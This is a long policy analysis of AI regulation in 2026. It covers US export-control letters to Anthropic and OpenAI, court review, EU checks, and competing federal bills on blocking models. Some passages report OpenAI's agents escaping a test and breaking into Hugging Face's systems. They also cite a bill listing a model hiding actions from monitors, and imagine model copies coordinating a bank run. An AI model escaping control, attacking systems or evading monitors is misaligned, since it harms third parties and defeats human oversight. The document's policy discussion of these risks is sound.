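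The exemption dates back at least to the export act of 1979, which a National Academies study described as the only major export control statute that exempted Commerce's actions from this kind of review. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body on procedure, took up the problem in *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), but Congress included an exemption again in 2018. The 2018 statute requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, but a private letter to one company does not amend them.

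The government could even argue that the exemption makes *Loper Bright* inapplicable to the export statute, because the Court based that decision on section 706. A judge might still insist on reading the statute independently.

A company can still bring constitutional claims, including one based on free speech. It can also argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court compared that argument to "a Hail Mary pass" and said it rarely succeeds.

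One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the June letter. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and has Canadian developers who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It filed its case on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Seven days later Commerce withdrew the licence requirement, so there was no restriction left for a judge to suspend.

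Withdrawing a restriction can end a case challenging it. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal over arms export licences after the State Department dropped its policy of refusing them, and vacated the lower court's judgment. Legion can cite a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that the government cannot end a case just by stopping what it was doing if it might start again. Commerce has expressly kept the right to reimpose its requirement on Anthropic.

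### Secret standards, purchasing and silence

Judges have difficulty reviewing a secret standard. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could withhold the classified evidence. A developer that disputed the National Security Agency's classified threshold for frontier models might also get only the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. It might not even have a case, since the review is voluntary and executive orders normally state that they create no rights enforceable in court.

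The government also has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. The Supreme Court limited this freedom somewhat in 2013, when it ruled that Congress could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight HIV. By the same logic, an agency may specify what it wants in a model it buys but should not use the contract to control what the developer says elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic gave the Pentagon considerably more freedom. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, warns of uncertainty for other contractors.

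Companies may also decide not to sue. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court in March but complied with the Commerce letter. When reporters asked about Legion's case, Anthropic referred them to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership". Complying was probably sensible, because Anthropic got its models back within three weeks, but the company with the best evidence therefore never asked a judge whether Commerce had read the law correctly.

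### When does a request become a threat?

The First Amendment bars officials from threatening to use their legal powers to punish or suppress a group's views, though they may criticise the group and try to persuade others to avoid it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the oversight office for the state's RAISE Act. The National Rifle Association alleged that in 2018, after a school shooting in Florida, the department's head, Maria Vullo, told the insurer Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment.

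The *Vullo* ruling forbids only threats aimed at speech. It clearly covers an official who threatens to delay a model unless it gives friendlier political answers. It is less useful against the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes the review as "voluntary" but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. However, officials gave cybersecurity as the reason for the request, and nobody has shown that they objected to anything the model said.

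The victim also has to prove the threat. A few weeks after *Vullo*, the Court dismissed a case in which social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove their posts. The users could not show that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. Users of an AI model would have the same problem if its developer gave in to pressure quietly. Even a victim who wins can be left without damages. An appeals court later found Vullo immune from them because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

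### Checks in the European Union

The European Parliament and the Council can each block the Commission's changes to the AI Act's compute threshold, but only with a large majority. Parliament needs 361 votes to object, and the Council needs 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

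These vetoes can block the Commission, but they are hard to use. In 2019 the Council unanimously rejected the Commission's list of 23 countries with weak controls on money laundering. In 2022 the Commission classed some gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments. Blocking this required 353 votes in Parliament, but only 278 members voted to object. Austria then challenged the decision in court and lost in September 2025, three and a half years after the Commission adopted it.

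EU law limits delegation more strictly than American law does. Legislators must settle the "essential elements" of a subject themselves. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on sea patrols because they gave border guards powers that only legislators could grant. If the Commission used its power over the threshold to create a licensing system, the Court would probably annul it for the same reason.

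The proportionality test limits individual decisions. A measure must be capable of achieving its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose burdens out of proportion to its benefit. If a filter would remove the danger, for example, the Commission should not make a company withdraw the whole model. But judges give the Commission considerable latitude on complex technical questions and usually intervene only when it has made an obvious error. They have more power over AI Act fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

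A company has two months to challenge a decision addressed to it, but a ruling can take many years. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and a court annulled the fine in 2022. Judges can suspend a decision in the meantime if the company shows urgent and serious harm.

Guidelines are harder to challenge in court than binding rules. In 2018 Belgium lost its challenge to a European Commission recommendation on online gambling because the recommendation was not binding. A company that objects to the Commission's guidance on which AI models count as general-purpose may therefore have to ignore it and wait for a decision it can contest, and most companies would rather comply.

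### Formal rules and informal pressure

Courts seem to restrain formal rules more than informal pressure. Judges struck down the Clean Power Plan, the emergency tariffs and the FDA's rule on laboratory tests, all of which officials had published with a stated legal basis. No court has ruled on the GPT-5.6 preview, and there may be nothing for a court to rule on. The comparison is a little unfair, because the public learns of every published rule but only some of the informal pressure.

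The Pentagon dispute also shows that judges can act quickly against government pressure when the target sues and officials have left a record. Within about a month, the San Francisco court suspended the measures against Anthropic, including a ban that Hegseth had announced without proper legal authority. A company with less money, or one that needed a favour from the same officials, might not have sued.

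| Limit | Degree of influence it restrains most | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Major questions doctrine | Prior approval | A clear statute, or a request with no rule behind it |
| *Loper Bright* | Any degree that depends on a new reading of a statute | Wording that openly gives officials the choice |
| Limits on delegation in the US | None to speak of | A stated purpose, even a broad one |
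| Free speech | Direction of content or research | A security reason, or a private demand |
| *Vullo* | Direction of content through threats | A threat that has nothing to do with speech |
| EU vetoes and "essential elements" | Testing and other duties that follow from a lower threshold | Guidelines and revisions to the code of practice |
| EU proportionality test | Conditions on access, including withdrawal | A technical judgment that courts are reluctant to question |

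In the US, scope creep is therefore most likely to occur through conditions on access and de facto licensing, especially when officials cite national security and deal with one company at a time. A court victory against a formal licensing rule would do little to prevent this and might encourage officials to rely on letters and requests instead. In the EU, scope creep is more likely to occur through guidance that companies follow because testing it in court would cost more than complying.

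## How can a safety mandate be kept narrow, and at what price?

Courts mostly enforce limits that legislators have written down, so the wording of a safety law largely determines how far officials can stretch it. But every limit also stops officials from doing something they might one day need to do. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies, several policy writers and members of Congress proposed designs for a federal law. They disagree most about whether any official should be able to stop a model.

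### The proposals and their authors' interests

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in the same week that Commerce sent its June letter. The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Outside evaluators would review each large developer's own risk assessment, and a government agency would have some way to block a dangerous model. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Anthropic would have to obey the rules, but so would its rivals, and Anthropic already publishes much of what the rules require. The framework presents the limits on the blocking power as options that legislators can "mix and match", so supporting it does not commit anyone to all of them.

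OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, also from June, would require CAISI to test the most capable models before release but would let it only recommend changes. Developers would still decide whether to release their models. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. Both features suit a company that wants to release models quickly nationwide.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that developers could opt in to certification by private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Under the plan in his June 2026 essay for FAI, government-licensed auditors would check each laboratory against its own safety framework, and the government could make certification compulsory or buy only from certified companies. Ball grants that laboratories would at first set their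 own standards, but argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent one and that the leading laboratories are best placed to try. He disclosed his coming job at OpenAI and an affiliation with Fathom, which promotes private auditors of this kind.

Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. The think tank politically opposes the administration, but Conner wants the limits to bind any president.

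On 23 July, members of the U.S. House introduced two bills. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would combine licensed private verifiers with an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary. It would also override state AI laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident.

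| Proposal | Can officials stop a model? | Who can change which developers the law covers? | When does a restriction end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, possibly only through a court | An agency would review the criteria every year | When the developer corrects the violation |
| OpenAI | No | Left for legislators to settle | Does not apply |
| Ball | No, but losing a certificate could cost a developer customers and insurance | Left for legislators to settle | Does not apply |
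| Center for American Progress | Yes, temporarily | Left for legislators to settle | On expiry, or if a court or Congress ends it |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, the Commerce Secretary | A Commerce official, who can only raise the thresholds | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order, which the Secretary can renew |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, after an incident | Homeland Security, by a yearly rule | No set date |

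### A closed list of risks

A law can keep its purpose from expanding by naming the dangers it covers and forbidding officials to act on any others. The FRONTIER Act's list of dangers is similar to the one in California's SB 53.

A safety mandate limited to listed dangers may miss the next one. In Britain, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controlled listed substances, so chemists altered the molecules slightly and shops sold the results as "legal highs". This gap helped lead Parliament in 2016 to stop banning products one by one and pass a much wider law, which prohibited the supply of almost anything psychoactive, with exceptions for things like alcohol and caffeine.

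A closed list of disasters also does little to limit a mandate if the trigger for using it is loose. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a listed disaster. This wording requires only the risk to be imminent, not the disaster, so an official could try to suspend a model because it might help someone build a weapon in two years.

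### Thresholds that officials cannot lower

If only a legislature can change a threshold, an agency can't extend the rules to smaller developers on its own. The drawback is policy drift, in which the rules stay the same while the technology they cover changes.

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official raise its threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation, but not lower it. The same clause requires the official to consider advances in algorithms, which would usually be a reason to lower the threshold. On Kaplan's figures, the bill would not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

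The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would have Homeland Security redefine who is covered every year, weighing any factors it "determines relevant". The bill does exempt anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Officials could not remove that exemption by rule, so this kind of clause protects university research more reliably than a promise of restraint.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) favors rules that select companies, for example by their yearly spending on AI research, over rules that select models. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House technology office. One example it gives of a model that a compute threshold can miss is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little computation for SB 1047 to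 cover it. The paper also lists questions that a compute threshold leaves open, such as whether to count failed training runs or the computation that produced artificial training data. Whoever answers those questions can change which models are covered, even if the number in the law stays the same.

A spending test is easier to check and spares small companies, but it misses a small company that builds something dangerous. It narrows the list of companies but may widen the range of activities regulated, because Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules that address a developer's activities as a whole. Anthropic's proposal combines the two approaches. It would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train their models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

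### Published criteria, deadlines and silence

De facto licensing works partly because a company doesn't know what officials want or when they will answer. Published criteria and a deadline remove both uncertainties, especially if the company may go ahead when the agency misses the deadline.

However, companies can prepare for a published test without making their products safer. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. A reasonable compromise is for testers to publish what counts as a pass but keep the exact questions secret.

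A deadline has a bigger drawback. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline, even for lack of staff. Khan (2026) objects to "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission" in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique of the plan. The rule would be weakest when testers were busiest, and developers could make them busier by submitting several models at once. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

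Under the 1938 drug law, applications also took effect automatically, normally after 60 days. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept replying that the application was incomplete, which restarted the clock each time, until reports of birth defects arrived. Her delays saved many children, but they relied on the sort of discretion that a deadline is meant to remove.

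Even a deadline without automatic approval may do some harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed their data. Letting an AI regulator extend a deadline once, with published reasons, would probably keep most of the deadline's benefit at a lower risk.

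### Reasons and court review

Officials cannot easily act on a grudge if they must justify their decisions to a judge in writing. Anthropic's strictest option would make the agency sue before it could fine a developer or block a model. In an emergency the agency could act first, but any restriction it imposed would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

An early draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill also relied on judges. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, it let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous. The July version lets the Commerce Secretary act without going to court. The power to block models grew in about seven weeks, before any committee had voted on the bill.

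The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could have a hearing inside the department, but a court could review the order during that time only if the developer brought a constitutional claim. Anthropic's Fable was offline for 18 days, so under this bill Commerce could have imposed the same shutdown and lifted it before a judge could consider whether the facts supported it. The procedure would still be better than the one used in June, because the Secretary would have to state a basis for the order, describe how the developer could get it lifted and tell Congress within three days.

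Requiring too much proof from a regulator can make its power useless. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency to choose the "least burdensome" way to control a dangerous chemical. The agency spent ten years on a ban covering most asbestos products, and in 1991 an appeals court threw out most of it. The agency banned no other existing chemical under that section of the act for the next 25 years, until Congress rewrote the law. A rule that lets officials act quickly but makes them prove their case within two or three weeks would reduce safety less.

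### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to stop the ratchet effect by preventing officials from keeping emergency powers by default.

Legislators often renew temporary powers instead of letting them expire. Sixteen sections of the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent a few months later. It kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Britain's Parliament passed a six-month terrorism law in 1974, renewed or replaced it for more than 25 years, and then passed a permanent one. Canada is a partial exception. In 2007 its House of Commons refused to renew two police powers from 2001, but Parliament brought them back in 2013.

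Regular reviews of ordinary agencies have also disappointed many of their supporters. Kearney (1990), in *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience*, found that 36 American states had adopted sunset laws since 1976 and that 12 of them had repealed or suspended those laws. These examples suggest that a sunset clause is a weak defence if renewal is easy and voting against renewal looks reckless, but they do not reliably show how often such laws are renewed. A review can also improve a law that legislators decide to keep.

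A safety mandate can also end too early. In July 2023, the Department of Homeland Security lost its power to inspect the security of high-risk chemical plants after one senator blocked a quick renewal, though no one had shown that the inspections were unnecessary. An AI safety law could end the same way, perhaps just as models became more dangerous.

Setting expiry dates for individual orders, as well as for the law, helps keep a mandate narrow. The FRONTIER Act has no sunset clause, but a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding on current facts. The Secretary can renew an order any number of times, so limiting how often it can be renewed without a court's approval would strengthen this provision.

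Congressional override, which Conner suggests, has a weak record. Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end President Trump's emergency on the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions. An override would be more useful if restrictions ended automatically unless Congress voted to continue them, but a deadlocked Congress would then let the restrictions on a dangerous model expire.

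### Older powers that officials can use instead

When a legal power expires, officials may be able to use another in its place. The main American export control statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a new statute in 2018. An AI law could have the same weakness, since careful limits on a new agency would not have stopped the June letter.

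The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground. Because the clause covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model, it might apply even to a request like the one OpenAI received before releasing GPT-5.6.

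The words "on the ground" leave a gap, because a future secretary could cite foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, and argue that the clause did not apply. Conner's version would be harder to avoid, because the requirements for disclosure and court review would apply whatever legal authority the government used. But covering every authority could slow ordinary export enforcement against a real foreign buyer.

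### A ban on content conditions

Legislators could forbid officials from making a model's release depend on how it answers political questions, and require them to publish every change they ask for. A secret demand would then be illegal in itself, so an employee who revealed one would be reporting an offence.

The ban needs exceptions, because refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent is also a choice about content. If the exceptions are limited to a closed list of risks, officials could still ask for that refusal. But they could not use the same law against a chatbot that, for example, misled voters about where to vote. They would need election law for that.

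Broadcasting shows the limits of such a ban. The Communications Act of 1934 denies the Federal Communications Commission any power of censorship. In September 2025 its chair, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's programme within hours, then brought it back the following week. The ban gave critics a clear rule to cite, but it did not stop the threat from working at first.

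Neither House bill contains a ban like this. Anthropic comes closest, with an option that would bar the agency from favouring or penalising a developer for reasons unrelated to its safety record or dangerous capabilities. Unlike a ban on content conditions alone, equal treatment would also help with one of Conner's scenarios, in which the government gives one political party early access to a new model before an election but not the other.

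### Separating the testers from the people who can block

When the same office tests AI systems and decides whether to block them, its head can ask the testers for a result that justifies a decision already made. Testers in a separate body have less reason to go along with that request, and they can say publicly that they found nothing to support the decision.

American aviation works partly this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot impose them. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's agencies. Regulators and companies adopt most of its recommendations, though sometimes only after years.

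OpenAI's plan includes the independent adviser but gives no one the power to act on the advice. Khan accepts that this avoids "a single government censor" but argues that disclosure and later lawsuits cannot undo a biological attack. OpenAI has since called for shared safety thresholds for deciding when development should slow or stop. Those would be hard to enforce unless some official had the power that OpenAI's plan withholds.

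The FRONTIER Act has the reverse problem, because the Secretary must consult the department's head of AI security but does not need that official's agreement, and can issue a provisional order before anyone has written a technical assessment. Anthropic's option would limit the agency more. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding of significant risk by the developer or its evaluator, and never on its own view of the danger. It therefore could not act on a danger that both the developer and the evaluator missed.

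### Who audits for whom?

Private auditors keep officials at a distance from the laboratories, but LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes compulsory insurance instead, so that insurers would lose their own money if they judged a risk badly. That gives insurers a good incentive to judge the risk of ordinary accidents carefully, but a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer can pay.

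*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that supports the objection. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories reduced pollution. Anthropic suggests similar measures, including pooled funding and random assignment in high-stakes cases.

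The FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers choose among licensed verifiers. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need one, so a verifier that lost a single client might lose much of its income. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The main penalty for poor work would be losing the licence, which would give verifiers a reason to be careful but also give the officials who grant licences a way to pressure them.

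King, a research fellow at FAI, argues that licensed verifiers can update their methods without a new law. Fathom, which wants a market of competing verifiers, supports the bill for much the same reason. Verifiers would have this flexibility, but few organisations can do the work yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries' audits, such as extensive use of confidential information. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent of them. However, politicians could influence government testers more easily, and private auditors are supposed to reduce that danger.

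### Two designs and two tests

Suppose millions of people let a new model manage their savings, and each copy follows its user's instruction to keep the money safe. Nobody has noticed that the copies can predict one another's behaviour and so coordinate without communicating. When a false rumour spreads, they all withdraw deposits from a healthy bank within an hour.

Under Anthropic's framework with all its optional limits, the agency probably could not act, because the model has not built a weapon, hacked a computer, escaped control or automated research. The evaluator could publish a warning, since Anthropic wants few restrictions on what evaluators may say, and banking regulators might have powers of their own. But the AI agency would have to wait for somebody to extend the list of covered risks.

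Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could not act before the first bank run either, because it can give orders only after an incident. If the run caused at least $100 million in damage that the developer had not intended, the department could order the developer that day to disable payments or shut the model down, which might save the second bank. Neither design could prevent harm that occurs entirely in the first incident.

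Suppose nothing has gone wrong, but a senior official wants the model to give kinder answers about the president before an election. The AI Kill Switch Act would help this official considerably. Its list of incidents includes a model hiding an action from a monitoring system or pursuing any goal its developer did not intend, and it sets no minimum amount of harm. A company running millions of agents will probably have minor incidents of this kind, which it must report within 15 days, so the official might already have reports to use against it.

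The official phones the company and mentions the file. An order would have to be proportionate, and the company could challenge it in the D.C. Circuit. During the challenge, though, the order would stay in force with no end date, the department could reject a request for reconsideration by not answering for five days, and disobeying the order could cost the company $20 million a day, so the company might change the answers before the official had written anything down.

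Anthropic's framework would leave the official with much less leverage. Minor incidents are not grounds for blocking a model, and the agency would have to go to court. The official's best threat would be to claim that the company's evaluator was not "sufficiently qualified", a listed violation that depends on judgement. A judge could then ask why the agency had accepted the same evaluator for a competitor. The threat might still delay the next model by a few weeks, so legislators should make the agency approve evaluators before they start work.

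What the looser bill covers can also depend on a few words. Lieu and Moran introduced it days after OpenAI confirmed the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). But the bill may not cover such an attack, because it excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped. Government lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, and OpenAI could argue that it had not.

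Both designs could be improved without merging them. Legislators could add an emergency power to Anthropic's framework for dangers outside its list. Using the power would require a judge's approval within days, and it would expire after a month unless Congress added the danger to the list. In the AI Kill Switch Act, legislators could require serious harm, or a credible threat of it, for every kind of incident and give each order an end date. These limits would remove most of the official's leverage but still let Homeland Security act after the bank run.

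## Does the danger of creep count against regulating AI now?

Good drafting can reduce the risk of scope creep but cannot remove it, so legislators still have to decide whether a safety law is worth the risk. Some critics would give the government no new power over AI. Others reply that officials would then improvise with cruder powers. A third group would fund testing and expertise now and leave most binding rules for later.

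### Refusing new powers

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's essay argues for leaving AI to the ordinary law on fraud, negligence and coercion, which applies whether or not the wrongdoer used a computer. Its main concern is "government becoming more powerful through AI", because the technology makes it much cheaper to monitor people, classify them and predict what they will do. It therefore treats official talk of safety as a reason for suspicion. Thierer, at the R Street Institute, responds to proposals such as Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the large AI companies. He prefers broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

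In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) objects to government approval of models before release. Researchers can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, but a language model can receive an almost endless variety of requests. Developers cannot fully predict their own models' mistakes, so Lyons concludes that a government certificate would give a false sense of security. He also argues that the approval process would cost start-ups more than they could easily bear. He thinks that companies have commercial reasons to police themselves, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos Preview, and that lawsuits will strengthen those reasons.

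The Mythos example is weaker than it looks. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, points out that releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal. Anthropic's restraint protects the public only if every other developer with a similar model is equally restrained. Lawsuits come after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. Lyons's argument about certificates is stronger, although a test that cannot prove a model safe may still show that it is dangerous.

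Winter and Bullock also argue that people who want no regulation usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become very powerful. Hardly anyone would let private buyers own nuclear weapons, and Winter and Bullock expect some regulation of any AI with comparable military uses. But they agree with critics of regulation that overregulating nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear plants could have prevented.

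In August David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a fair answer to the claim that rules would cripple the industry, but it does not address the fear of political control.

A bigger problem for this position is that the government can already coerce AI companies. Congress had passed no AI safety statute when Commerce sent its June letter, so rejecting new bills would not have removed that power. Someone who wants to keep officials away from AI also needs Congress to restrict the powers they already have.

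### Legislating before an emergency

Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a choice between regulation that is "well thought out and contestable today" and regulation that is "indiscriminate and panicked later". They admit that a classified benchmark and a list of trusted partners would let officials favor some companies over others, but think the threat of cyberattacks justifies that risk. They add that large companies may hesitate to adopt new models if nobody can tell them how risky those models are. Although they were defending an executive order, they conclude that stable policy will have to come from Congress as long as a phone call can change the president's mind.

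After the events of June, others made a more specific version of this argument. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that export controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, whereas Commerce cut off a whole class of users from a working service. It recommends that Commerce publish its criteria for restricting a model and that Congress then write them into law. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, also wants Congress to settle the matter. Rozenshtein contrasts the "standardless export letter" with Amodei's proposal, published the same month, which would create a power to block models and include protection against political favouritism.

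However, officials would keep their older powers unless Congress made the new procedure exclusive, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do. A statute is also harder to undo than a letter like the one Commerce withdrew after 18 days.

Passing an AI law calmly now would not rule out Congress passing another in a panic later. The United States already had a drug safety law when thalidomide caused a scandal, and Congress still passed a much stronger one in 1962. The existing law may have made that easier, because Congress could expand the powers of an agency that was already reviewing drugs. Still, a country with no procedure is likely to do worse in an emergency than a country with a mediocre one.

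Congress may not take this advice anyway. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that people outside Anthropic had responded coolly to Amodei's latest proposals.

### Building capacity before rules

Winter and Bullock start from the possibility that AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, and building a competent public body takes years. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to spend almost without limit on preparing for it. They argue that a measure would be worth funding even if it had a 95% chance of being useless.

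Their list includes reporting duties, whistleblower protection, model testing, better security at laboratories and higher pay for government experts. They consider the burden on companies very light. They estimate that the Biden administration's abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department every few months.

Critics may say that regulators given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern and do not promise that officials will never abuse the powers. They answer that the measures they list give officials little coercive power, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers, whose danger they illustrate with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

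Their answer about coercion is fairly convincing, but their answer about supervision is less so. They count the White House among the supervisors, and in 2026 much of the pressure on AI companies came from the White House itself. They would also let an agency define "frontier model" and keep updating the definition, a power that California's legislators removed from SB 53. Their reason is policy drift. A few months after the veto of SB 1047, which had a $100 million cost threshold, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency that can update the definition to account for such changes can also extend its rules to small developers.

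Ball made a related case for waiting when he spoke to the podcaster Rob Wiblin in September 2025. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90%, yet he opposed ambitious regulation because "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules are hard to reverse and shape what follows. He gave the example of open models. Wide access to them might stop a few AI companies from becoming too powerful, or it might turn out to be a terrible idea. A government that restricted them too early could cause the concentration of power it should be worried about.

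Ball made exceptions for measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, and he supported SB 53. He has since moved somewhat towards formal rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote him calling government access to models through back channels "opaque and essentially lawless", and his June 2026 plan would have the government license auditors.

But expertise helps only if officials use it. The government had CAISI in June 2026 and still acted through a private letter. Officials who learn of a danger but have no suitable legal power may use an unsuitable one, so better testing could lead them to improvise more often.

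The case for waiting also depends on having time to wait. Amodei, who now wants binding rules, writes that "everything is happening faster" and that AI is overtaking people in one field after another. Winter and Bullock accept that a substantive response could become necessary if dangerous systems are imminent, so their disagreement with him is partly about when such systems will arrive.

### Patel's case against coordination

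Patel published *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* in March 2026, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accepts much of the usual argument for regulation. Safety work takes money and time, so a company that does it alone falls behind its rivals, and a government could solve this by making every company do it. But he thinks the harms of government coordination would outweigh the benefits, because the state is itself one of the main dangers.

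His first reason is that AI safety terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk", he writes, "can mean whatever the government wants them to mean". He warns that a law built on such terms would hand a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". Officials could call a model manipulative for telling users that the president's tariffs are a mistake, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. If a developer trained a model to have its own sense of right and wrong, officials could call that an autonomy risk and forbid it.

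Patel gives a good example of scope creep through the reinterpretation of a single vague word. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used this to collect almost every phone record in America, on the theory that all of them were relevant because some might prove useful later. A secret court approved the programme, which ran for years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013.

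He also estimates how cheap surveillance could become. America has about 100 million security cameras. If an AI model looked at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, it would process about 3.15 × 10^14 frames a year. Patel assumes 1,000 tokens (the units in which models handle text and images) per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens:

3.15 × 10^14 × 1,000 × ($0.10 ÷ 10^6) ≈ $31.5 billion a year

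He expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would bring the cost to about $300 million after two years. The estimate excludes the cost of connecting the cameras and acting on what they record, but it shows why he thinks law and custom will soon be the only real barriers.

Patel would prefer bans on specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, along with laws against government abuse of AI. He compares AI to industrialisation, which also produced terrible weapons that free societies restricted without giving the state control of every factory. He then raises the strongest objection to his own view, that no government will leave such a powerful technology wholly unregulated. He admits that he does not know how to design a regulator that would not tempt officials to seize control.

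Patel's point about vague terms supports better definitions as much as it supports having no law. SB 53, for example, has a closed list of catastrophic risks, so a regulator could not count a chatbot's opinion of tariffs as one. Bans on harmful uses also work poorly when no person chose the use. Four months after Patel's essay, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and a ban on cyberattacks would not have set security requirements for that test.

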